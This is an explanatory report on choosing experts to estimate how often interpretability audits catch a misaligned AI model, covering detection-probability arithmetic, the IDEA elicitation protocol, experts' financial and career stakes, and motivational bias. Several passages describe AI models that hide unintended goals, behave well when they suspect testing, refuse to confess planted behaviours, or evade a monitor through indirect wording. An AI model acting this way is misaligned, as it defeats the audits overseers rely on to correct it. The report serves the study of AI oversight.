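# Choosing experts and handling their interests when estimating how well interpretability audits work

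## What the experts are asked, and how much their answer matters

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model has hidden or unintended goals or behaviors. Some audits examine the model's internal computations as well as its answers, using methods from interpretability research. People who model AI risks want to know how likely such an audit is to expose a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Nobody can yet measure that probability for the models that matter most, so risk modelers have to ask experts. The experts who know the methods best often helped to build them, and may have careers, shares or reputations tied to them. Outsiders have less at stake but know less about the methods, and they make errors of their own. The choice of experts can therefore change the estimate, which can affect whether a model is released.

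### Interpretability and alignment audits

A language model is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers that training adjusts until the network produces useful text. Developers design the training, but nobody writes the resulting computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, whereas ordinary testing examines only its outputs. Early work on image networks, in 2014, showed that the first layers respond to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into many separate, more readable features, and by mid-2024 researchers could run them on models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues still see a wide gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do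 it.

For safety, interpretability audits are attractive mainly because they might detect deception. A model with a hidden goal might behave well whenever it is probably being tested, so its answers would look the same as a harmless model's. Any evidence of the goal may be in the model's internals instead.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides models for an auditing game, an experiment in which auditors look for a flaw that another team planted. Researchers trained each of its 56 language models to show one of 14 behaviors, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigates each model. Some of its tools are "black-box", meaning they send prompts and read replies, and others are "white-box", meaning they examine the model's internals.

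Developers also assess their own products before release. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5 includes an alignment assessment, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the alignment risk of another model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". Readers can't tell from a phrase like that how likely the assessment would have been to catch a problem.

The detection probability is the chance that a specified audit reveals a specified kind of misalignment when it is present. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists as a key assumption of model evaluation that existing auditing techniques can detect misalignment, which is in effect an assumption about this probability. Treating a clean audit as proof that the misalignment is absent implicitly sets the probability to 1.

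### Why nobody can simply measure it

Doctors measure a test's sensitivity by running it on patients whose illness they have confirmed some other way. To measure an audit's sensitivity, auditors would need models known to be misaligned in the relevant sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. The worrying kind of deception is strategic, meaning that the system acts because of the false belief its action will cause, as a poker player does when bluffing. An opossum playing dead also misleads, but by reflex, and a detector that works on reflexive deception may not work on strategic deception.

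It is hard to tell whether a language model planned to conceal something or just picked up a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications under a skewed reward. It described applicants of certain nationalities in more critical language, and a monitor that penalized any open mention of nationality didn't catch this. It is unclear whether a deception detector should flag this model, so the model can't serve as a test case for one. Deliberately training a model to deceive helps less than one would hope, because its motives and beliefs are still in doubt.

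Rare behavior is a separate obstacle. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that current techniques look for inputs on which a model behaves catastrophically, and that there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence about behavior that appears on one input in a billion.

The models of most concern also do not exist yet. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and describe how this makes risk models hard to validate, since analysts normally check them against outcomes and here the whole purpose is to avoid those outcomes. The evidence experts can draw on is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the relevant literature small, fast-moving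 and dominated by preprints and reports.

This is the usual setting for expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities, but also the one where it is weakest. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no data to calibrate on, and that relying heavily on elicitation shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective opinion. They would like better evaluations to replace some of this elicitation. Until those exist, a decision about release depends on someone's guess at the detection probability, whether or not that guess is stated.

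### From detection probability to undetected risk

Write *m* for the probability, before the audit, that the model is misaligned, and *d* for the detection probability. The chance that the model is misaligned and the audit misses it is

*m* × (1 − *d*).

If *m* = 10% and the experts say *d* = 0.8, the undetected risk is 10% × 0.2 = 2%. If they say *d* = 0.3, it is 10% × 0.7 = 7%. The model, the audit and the prior are the same in both cases, but a different panel changes the result 3.5-fold. A developer with a limit of 5% would release the model in the first case but not in the second.

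The table extends the example. Its last column gives the probability that a model is misaligned given that it passed the audit, assuming the audit raises a false alarm on one harmless model in ten.

| Detection probability | Misaligned and missed | Misaligned, given a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7% | 8.0% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 5.8% |
| 0.80 | 2% | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

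The 10% is only an illustration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts think a loss of control over AI within several years is implausible, while others think it is likely. Opinions about *m* presumably vary as widely. But the 3.5-fold ratio doesn't depend on *m*, which cancels out.

In ratio terms, disagreement matters most near the top of the scale. Raising the estimate from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the undetected risk fivefold, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts it by less than a quarter. In percentage points, the second change is larger, at 2 points compared with 0.4. Which measure a decision-maker should care about depends on how strict the limit is.

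*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a related result for audits that count failures across many cases. Suppose *C* cases went well and *U* hidden failures exist, so that true alignment is *C*/(*C* + *U*). The audit uncovers each hidden failure with probability *p* and finds *X* of them. The audited figure, *C*/(*C* + *X*), is never lower than the true one. Anyone who knows *p* can correct the figure by replacing *X* with *X*/*p*. With 90 good cases and 6 uncovered failures, the raw figure is 94%, and the corrected figure is 92% if *p* is 0.8 or 82% if *p* is 0.3. Without *p*, the audit gives only an upper bound on true alignment. The paper adds that if audits get worse as systems grow, the audited figure can stay flat while true alignment falls toward zero.

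### Writing a question that everyone reads the same way

Suppose the organizers ask, "How likely is it that interpretability would catch a misaligned model?" One expert pictures a small model with a planted quirk and a month to audit it, and says 0.8. Another pictures a future system that strategically hides its goal, with a week left before release, and says 0.3. The two experts may not disagree about anything, and the average of their answers, 0.55, isn't an estimate for either case.

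A usable version has to be much longer. The details here are invented:

> Suppose the version of model M that its developer plans to release on March 1 has a goal the developer did not intend, and hides that goal whenever it is probably being tested. Four auditors who did not build M examine it for ten working days. They may prompt it freely and use the tools on the attached list to read its weights and internal activity, but they do not see its training data. They report a detection only if they name the goal correctly and give evidence that a second team can reproduce. Their procedure raises a false alarm on at most 5 of every 100 models that have no such goal. What is the probability that they report a detection?

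Because the question opens with "suppose", an expert who doubts that M is misaligned has to set that doubt aside when estimating *d*. The doubt belongs in *m*, and letting it affect *d* as well would count it twice. The expert has to be equally careful about what kind of misalignment to suppose, including how it arose, because audit success in *AuditBench* varied greatly with the method researchers had used to train the behavior in.

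The list of tools determines whether the estimate covers a whole audit or only what interpretability adds. These two estimates can differ widely, since the *AuditBench* agent did best with black-box tools. Access to training data can matter as much as any tool, as it did in an auditing game that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes.

It is easy to forget how much time an auditor has and what information it starts with. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looks for a bias that researchers planted in a model's clinical reasoning. It has a limited number of turns, and requesting an interpretability readout uses two of them. It starts with ten of the model's answers that contain the bias. An auditor of a real product would not be given such answers, so an expert who has this kind of experiment in mind will probably give too high an estimate for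 the real case.

The auditor has to report whether a bias exists and, if so, what it is. Weaker standards are possible, such as a score above some threshold or a general suspicion on the team. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone will probably not persuade decision-makers, though it could still guide research or sway the people who find it credible. The probability that the auditors notice a bias is therefore different from the probability that the company stops the release. The false-alarm limit is needed because an audit that flags every model has a detection probability of 1. Redwood Research also cautions that enough optimization pressure might make any model look misaligned.

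The nearest public forecast is too loosely defined to use in the formula above. Manifold's *AI honesty #3* is a play-money prediction market on whether interpretability tools for detecting AI deception will exist by 2027, and one copy shows a price of 48%. The market's creator admits to having no clear definition of "deceptive" and promises to accept one that captures even 40% of the usual meaning.

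Even careful organizers can ask a fairly exact question that experts interpret differently. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model, if a given hacking exercise was the hardest the model could solve. They discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, and noticed that others were making different assumptions about whether the model could solve the exercise once or consistently, whether it had one attempt or several, and how strong the victim's defenses were. A later paper from the same research program, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, fixed the first ambiguity by defining "can solve" as success more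 than nine times out of ten.

### The IDEA procedure

Both papers use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares it with four others used in health care. In IDEA, each expert gives a final answer privately and the answers are combined by arithmetic, whereas some protocols push the group toward a consensus.

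As Murray and colleagues set it out in the methodology paper, the steps are these:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the scenario and the background evidence alone, then gives a first estimate with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organizers collect the estimates, pick out the largest disagreements and bring the experts together to talk about them. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, probe the reasoning.
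3. **Estimate.** Each expert, again alone, gives a second estimate. Nobody has to change an answer or agree with the group.
4. **Aggregate.** The organizers combine the second estimates.

For each estimate, the expert gives four numbers in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies between the first two. The order is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts consider the extremes before they settle on a best guess. For a detection probability, an expert might answer 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 80%.

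For the 2025 pilot, the organizers invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The experts had fifteen minutes for each exercise: seven and a half for the first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for revision. On the easiest exercise, one expert first estimated 75%, while the other six in the published table gave between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert revised the estimate to 30%, the kind of correction that discussion and revision are meant to produce.

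The discussion also led the experts to different views depending on their group. The organizers had split them into two groups with the same materials and procedure. One group came to think that a model able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals of limited skill. The other decided that tidy exercises reveal little about the messy work of real malware development. On the fourth exercise, the first group's estimates ended between 55% and 60%, and the second group's at 33%. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55%. With so few people this proves little, but it is a direct observation, in AI risk work, of an estimate that depended heavily on who took part in the discussion.

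A full-scale application followed in December 2025. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, and the researchers put the effort at weeks or months. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, but think publishing them is useful partly because it lets experts find out exactly where they disagree.

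In the aggregation step, the calculation samples each expert's answer with equal probability. This preserves the spread of opinion and gives each expert equal weight in the result. A change in who sits on the panel can therefore move the result across the 5% limit, even if no expert changes an answer. In the example with the 10% prior, if six of nine experts say 0.8 and three say 0.3, the average undetected risk is 3.7%. If three say 0.8 and six say 0.3, it is 5.3%.

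As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an expert elicitation of the detection probability of an interpretability audit. The large expert study closest in subject, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts to rank risks. Murray and colleagues believe their methodology should extend to loss of control, but say they have so far tested it in depth only on cyber offense. Extending it to interpretability audits would be a considerable step, because their cyber experts could start from incident reports and a baseline rate of success without AI, while a panel on audits would have no record of real cases.

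## What interpretability researchers, skeptics and generalists have at stake

Without a record of real cases to check against, a panel on interpretability audits could give a badly slanted estimate and nobody might notice for years. What the panel's members stand to gain or lose from the answer therefore matters. Company filings, funding announcements and author lists document many interests among the people best qualified to serve, but having an interest doesn't prove bias. To show bias, someone would have to compare these people's estimates with real results, or with the estimates of similar people who lack the interest, and nobody appears to have done either.

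The table lists the main interests. Most of them can push an expert's estimate up or down, depending on whose model the auditors examine and which tools they use.

| Group | Interest | Reason to answer high | Reason to answer low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | Salary or shares from an AI developer | A reassuring audit helps the employer release its model | The model belongs to a competitor |
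| | Work for an interpretability startup | The audit uses the startup's tools | The audit leaves those tools out |
| | Grants | Funders like to see progress | Funders pay for unsolved problems |
| | Papers and years spent on one method | The method is on the list of tools | A rival method is on the list instead |
| | Worry about dangerous AI | A high estimate attracts talent to the field | A high estimate could excuse a risky release |
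| Skeptics | A competing research program | The audit relies mainly on that program's methods | Money may move away from interpretability |
| | Doubts already stated in public | Conceding a point makes a critic look fair | A high estimate means a retraction |
| Generalists | Dependence on other people's accounts | Published successes and confident experts | A prominent skeptic |

### Salaries and shares

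Many interpretability researchers work for the companies whose models an audit would examine. An employee who tells a panel that the company's audits would probably miss a misaligned model takes a risk at work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside investigation of the company, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. Its author, thezvi, sees a potential chilling effect on others, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for the firings.

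Shares increase the amount of money at stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a large interpretability program, has traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. In *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, Fore (2026) estimates that the average employee is worth over $40 million and that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) cautions that the company's filing does not show how much each person holds, and that outside estimates vary widely. The filing does show that holders of Anthropic stock options had total paper gains of $119 billion on September 30. That is about $22 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, although former employees may hold some of it.

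Someone with $40 million in Anthropic shares gains or loses $400,000 when the price moves by 1%. Most panel estimates would never move the price that much, but one that delayed a flagship model might. The shareholder therefore has a reason to give a high estimate for an audit of Anthropic's own model and a low one for an audit at OpenAI or Google.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell up to another 35% once the company has reported its 2026 earnings, so any who join a panel soon will probably still own a lot of stock. But a person who has to hold shares for years also loses if a misaligned model passes a weak audit and causes a disaster, so the incentive to exaggerate is weaker than one would expect from the sums involved.

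Anthropic shareholders who pledge to give their equity away still have an interest in its value, because they presumably want their gifts to be worth as much as possible. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that employees hired before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and that Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. If some of the money goes to AI safety groups, researchers who never worked at Anthropic will also depend on its share price.

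### What Amodei discloses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discloses some of the company's interests in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that Anthropic is investing in interpretability startups and will try to apply interpretability commercially to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He says this partly to encourage competitors to invest too if they don't want Anthropic to gain that advantage. The essay also advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team.

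The startup investment is probably the less important of the two interests. Amodei names no startups, but SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among the investors in Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. The article also quotes Amodei calling mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, one of the best bets for making AI understandable. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, puts Anthropic's contribution at $1 million, which is 2% of the round and a trivial sum for Anthropic.

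Much more is at stake in Anthropic's own use of interpretability. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and expects such scans to be a key part of how the company tests and deploys its most capable models. Anthropic would then use the detection probability to help decide when it can sell those models.

The essay's policy argument creates a less obvious incentive. Amodei asks AI companies to put more resources into interpretability, and supports limits on chip exports to China partly because they could give the research more time. Both positions make sense only if interpretability is promising but unfinished. Anyone making this case has a reason to give a low detection probability for an audit today and a high one for an audit after years of investment. Amodei's forecasts roughly fit this pattern, but so would those of a neutral person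 who thought the technology was improving.

### Startups with tools to sell

Goodfire's business depends on how well interpretability works, which the panel would be judging. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes a platform that customers can use to inspect models, change their behavior and monitor them in use. By November OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for $5 billion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The companies did not reach a deal. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers saw more long-term value in staying independent and selling to several AI developers.

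For that plan to work, developers have to believe that looking inside a model reveals problems they would otherwise miss. The staff have their careers as well as money at stake in this belief. Goodfire describes people who left startups and nonprofits they had founded, or put academic careers on hold, because they considered interpretability the most important technical problem of their generation. They believed this before they had shares, and the belief may be why they took them. For nearly every interest in the table, it is similarly unclear whether the interest led to the belief or the belief led to the interest.

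Goodfire now has ties to two rival developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names it as one of four outside organizations that will assess models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish findings. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi.

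The other three organizations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, test models and the safeguards around them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, after several joint projects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, and the two organizations intend a longer one in early 2027. An assessor who wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which employees they talk to. But assessors depend on a reputation for finding problems, and a lenient report that later proved wrong would damage that reputation.

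### Grants, papers and favorite methods

Publication rewards can distort an estimate even if every panelist is honest. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability papers can be accepted for a new method without any demonstration that it is useful. Reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat earlier ones on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no such agreed standard. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, and many don't compare their method with simpler alternatives.

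A researcher in this system builds a career on methods that nobody has required to work in practice. The literature itself may be a larger problem, because a neutral outsider who reads it will see many new methods and few fair comparisons, and will probably conclude that the tools work better than they do. In AxBench, a benchmark that did make a fair comparison, prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behavior. Steering is a different task from detecting a hidden goal, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it shows how a method can look better than it is when nobody has compared it with the alternatives.

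Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The rate in the wider field could well be higher, since people submitting to that workshop knew its theme. Their position paper doesn't measure how much this problem inflates estimates of audit performance. They also advocate for interpretability, arguing that developers cannot fully establish a model's alignment without it.

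Researchers who have spent years on a single method have a more personal stake. Someone known for sparse autoencoders would take a low estimate for an audit built on them as a judgment of that work, but might be quite harsh about an audit built on a competing technique. A panel's list of permitted tools can therefore change which of its members have a reason to give a high estimate.

Researchers seeking grants often have reason to give the opposite message, that much remains unsolved. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. Much of their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists what researchers can't yet do, and it argues that many of the benefits will have to wait until they can. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* asks for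 federal grants, prizes and tax credits, arguing that interpretability trails far behind AI capabilities. Anyone who told a panel that audits already catch 95% of misaligned models would undermine requests like these. The unsolved problems may still be real.

Some researchers may also fear how others will use a high estimate. The same memo presents interpretability as a way to reduce barriers to adopting advanced AI, and mentions military and intelligence uses. A researcher who thinks such deployments are dangerous could be tempted to give a low estimate. In the earlier example, with a 10% prior and a 5% limit on undetected risk, the release is blocked if the panel's average detection probability falls below 0.5. An expert who privately believes the probability is 0.6 and wants to stop the release would not have to understate it by much. This motive is conjecture, unlike the shareholdings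 and funding requests, which are on record.

### A small and connected pool of specialists

One biased expert among nine does limited damage. If that expert lowers an honest answer by 0.4, the average undetected risk in the example rises by 0.44 percentage points. The risk changes by a full percentage point if all nine shift their answers by only 0.1 in the same direction. Interests that specialists share are therefore more worrying than one person's large shareholding, and interpretability specialists share many interests.

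*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how much interpretability researchers have at stake. It has 29 authors, including many of the people an organizer would think of first. On the title page, six list Apollo Research as their affiliation, three Anthropic, three MIT, two Google DeepMind and two Northeastern University. The other 13 each list a different affiliation, including Goodfire and METR.

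Suppose someone uses this list to choose a panel on an audit of an OpenAI model. Five authors work for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which compete with OpenAI. Another eight belong to Apollo Research, Goodfire or METR, which are now assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company. Nine of the remaining 16 are at universities. But all 16 have written a paper with employees of two AI developers, so a rule against recent co-authors would exclude them all. The affiliations date from 2025, and some will have changed.

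Other ties don't appear on a title page. Amodei thanks two of the authors, Tom McGrath of Goodfire and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, for comments on drafts of his essay. Eric Schmidt, who cofounded Schmidt Sciences, invested in Goodfire's latest round. People also change employers. McGrath led a research team at Google DeepMind before joining Goodfire, and Nick Cammarata, whose work interested OpenAI's chief executive during the acquisition talks, is a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. An academic who owns no shares today may reasonably hope for a job offer from a company that grants them.

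The list exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an organization putting together a review tends to include people its staff already know. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* has 12 authors, and only Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University also worked on the *Open Problems* review. Eleven of the 12 have a university affiliation, so there are specialists outside the AI companies. But Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's internals, which the developers of the most powerful models usually keep private. The researchers with the fewest ties to AI companies are therefore likely to have the least experience with the models that matter most.

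### What skeptics stand to lose

Skeptics' interests are easy to overlook because no stock exchange filing lists them. The most obvious is a competing research program. The Federation of American Scientists' memo names two other parts of a safety strategy: evaluations, which test what models do, and control, which tries to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. All three draw on some of the same funders and the same supply of researchers. If the government made interpretability a strategic priority, as the memo recommends, the other two could lose funding. The case for control is also stronger if audits often fail, because more misaligned models would get through.

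Redwood Research, which works on control, is the source of the argument that evidence from a model's internals will probably not persuade decision-makers. This view fits its research program well. The program may have influenced the view, or people who doubted interpretability may have chosen to work on control. We can't tell which from affiliations alone, just as we can't for Goodfire's staff.

A specialist in behavioral testing has a reason to give a low figure when asked how much interpretability *adds* to an audit, but a high one when asked how well a whole audit works if it relies mostly on behavioral tests. An organizer who recruits a "skeptic" to balance the panel could therefore end up with another optimist if the question covers every tool.

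Experts also have a stake in their past public statements. Someone who has argued for years that interpretability cannot reliably find misalignment would find it embarrassing to give an estimate as high as 0.8. They could avoid doing so by imagining misalignment that is harder to detect than the kind in the question, especially if the question is vague. Proponents could likewise keep their estimates high by imagining an easier kind. Neither group has to defend its past statements this way. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's best-known researchers, has publicly scaled back his hopes for interpretability, for example.

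Some skeptics are specialists themselves. Orgad and colleagues credit Stephen Casper with the argument that weak evaluation holds back practical tools, and Casper is an author of the *Open Problems* review. Such a critic would count as a skeptic on a panel but may still want the field to succeed and receive funding, which a skeptic from a competing program may not.

### What generalists borrow from others

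Forecasters and risk analysts usually have no shares in Goodfire and no method to defend. They may care about their record of accuracy, which is a useful incentive but a weak one when nobody will learn the right answer soon. Their main difficulty is that they have to learn most of what they know about interpretability from people who do have stakes.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo shows how this can happen. Its author wrote it during a six-month, part-time policy fellowship and cites Amodei's essay six times. The memo cites the published skeptics, Hendrycks and Hiscott, once, in a sentence conceding that interpretability "has attracted some skepticism". It presents Amodei's personal bet on when interpretability will mature as something that "AI companies project". It also calls interpretability the AI equivalent of an MRI, whereas Amodei describes an "MRI for AI" as a long-run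 aspiration. The memo does acknowledge real limits, such as the side effects of editing a model's knowledge, but a reader who relied on it would get one chief executive's view and might mistake it for an industry consensus.

Published successes can mislead in the same way. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million readable features in a medium-sized Claude model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. The features found would then be at most about 3% of the total, and nobody knows whether a hidden goal would be among them. He also describes an auditing game in which several teams found the planted flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. A generalist could easily estimate a detection probability of 0.8 from this account, even though it omits how many teams failed and how much the tools contributed.

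To discount such reports properly, a panelist has to know how the methods fail. For instance, a probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept in a model's internal activity. Sharkey and colleagues explain that probes detect correlations and may not find what drives the model's behavior. A probe for deception could therefore do well in a demonstration and fail on a model that deceives in a different way. Without this knowledge, generalists can only apply a general rule, such as halving whatever the enthusiasts claim. They may also defer to a famous skeptic and give too low an estimate.

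A generalist may not care how the estimate turns out, and so have no motivational bias, but can still reproduce the bias of whoever supplied the information. The memo's author thanks four people for ideas and comments, and two of them, Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, co-wrote the *Open Problems* review. If the memo's author and Sharkey sat on the same panel, the organizers would count two estimates, but one would partly repeat the other.

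## How a stake changes a probability estimate

Suppose the evidence supports a detection probability of about 0.4, and one panelist owns shares in the company that wants to release the model. The panelist might privately agree with 0.4 but report 0.5, or might sincerely conclude from the same evidence that the probability is 0.5. The organizers see 0.5 in both cases. Paying for accuracy can discourage misreporting, but it does little about the sincere error, which the panelist may not notice.

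Risk analysts call both of these motivational bias. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) defines the term as the influence on a judgment of how desirable or undesirable events, consequences, outcomes or choices are. The bias can be conscious, as when a contractor underestimates costs to win a bid. It can also be unconscious, as when people who plan software projects underestimate how long the work will take, which they often do even when nobody is pressuring them and they gain nothing from the error.

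### Five kinds of motivational bias

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list five kinds, with remedies for each. The examples in the table apply their list to audits.

| Kind | What happens | Example on an audit panel | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | Liking or disliking something colors the judgment | A panelist who distrusts a company underrates its audits | Neutral wording; asking for the same judgment in another way |
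| Confirmation | The wish to confirm a belief makes the search for evidence selective | The inventor of a method remembers the auditing games it won | Experts with different views; asking for evidence on the other side |
| Desirability of a good outcome | Hoping for an event makes it seem likelier | A researcher who hopes audits will work expects them to | Scoring rules; hypothetical bets; splitting the question into parts |
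| Undesirability of a bad outcome | The wish to be careful pushes the estimate toward harm | A panelist who believes 0.5 says 0.3 to be safe | The same, with the bets reversed |
| Desirability of an option | The estimate moves toward whatever favors a preferred decision | A shareholder who wants the release gives a high estimate | Experts and stakeholders with different views; incentives and accountability |

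The last kind fits the shareholder best, and it is also the one for which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence.

They consider all motivational biases hard to correct. Many errors of reasoning are easier to correct because an analyst can explain the logic. For example, someone who thinks "A and B" is likelier than A alone will usually accept the correction. An analyst who suspects wishful thinking has no such argument, because an estimate of 0.5 breaks no rule of probability and nobody knows the right answer.

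The most concrete remedy is a hypothetical bet. An expert might say that, over a long series of audits like the one in the question, the share of misaligned models caught is as likely to be above 0.7 as below it. The analyst then asks whether the expert would rather win $100 if the share turns out above 0.7 or if it turns out below. An expert who believes the estimate should have no preference. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts strongly prefer one side, and that the analyst can then easily get them to move the number until they are indifferent. The method presumably works best on people who half know that they are exaggerating. An expert who has come to fully believe an exaggerated estimate will be indifferent between the bets, so their answer won't reveal the exaggeration.

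Splitting the question into parts can magnify an expert's slant, because small slants in each part compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the hidden goal leaves a trace the tools can show, a 0.7 chance that the auditors then notice it, and a 0.7 chance that they then identify the goal correctly. The product is 0.39. Adding 0.1 to each part gives 0.58, and subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.25. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt mention risk assessments that are deliberately cautious at each step, and this caution can compound in the same way.

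### Where the bias enters

A stake can affect which evidence an expert recalls before they think of a number. Proponents may remember the auditing games in which teams found the planted flaw, while skeptics may remember the probes that failed. This selective recall can be unintentional, but an expert may also deliberately omit a failed audit from their written reasons. In the IDEA procedure, panelists discuss these reasons as a group, so one person's selective evidence can shift the estimates of panelists who have no stake.

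The expert also has to interpret the question, and may choose the reading that suits their past statements. Nobody can easily show that the choice was deliberate, since a vague question allows several readings.

The desirability biases act mainly when the expert settles on a number. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt think these biases can return when a group combines its judgments, because a discussion that aims at consensus can push people further in the direction they already leaned. IDEA's private second estimate limits the pressure to agree, but it doesn't help much if everyone was hoping for the same result from the start.

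A stake's effect on an estimate is easiest to overlook in the range. Suppose the decision-maker wants the undetected risk to be at most 5% even at the lowest plausible detection probability. With a 10% prior, that probability must be at least 0.5. If an expert's honest best guess is 0.6, with a range from 0.3 to 0.8, the risk at the low end is 7%, which blocks the release. If the expert raises only the low end, to 0.5, the model passes. Organizers who compare only best guesses won't notice, because the best guess is still 0.6. A skeptic can instead raise the implied risk by lowering the bottom of the range to 0.1.

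### Payment by the Brier score

Economists usually try to prevent deliberate misreporting with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which experts expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Under the best-known example, the Brier score, an expert loses money in proportion to the squared difference between the reported probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the many proper scoring rules all reward honesty equally well but differ in how strongly they encourage experts to gather information before answering.

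They reward honesty only if the expert cares about nothing except the payment. Let *p* be the expert's real belief and *r* the reported probability. The expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so an expert without a stake minimizes the error by choosing *r* = *p*. Now suppose the expert also gains *b* times the reported probability, perhaps because a high estimate is good for an employer. The expert then wants to maximize

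*b* × *r* − (*r* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

Setting the derivative, *b* − 2(*r* − *p*), to zero gives

*r* = *p* + *b*/2,

with the report stopping at 0 or 1 if the formula goes beyond them. With a belief of 0.4 and *b* = 0.2, the expert reports 0.5. The exaggeration earns 0.02 from the stake and costs 0.01 in accuracy. For a skeptic who gains from a low estimate, *b* is negative, and a belief of 0.4 with *b* = −0.2 becomes a report of 0.3. With the 10% prior, the undetected risk is 5% according to the proponent and 7% according to the skeptic, though both believe it is 6%.

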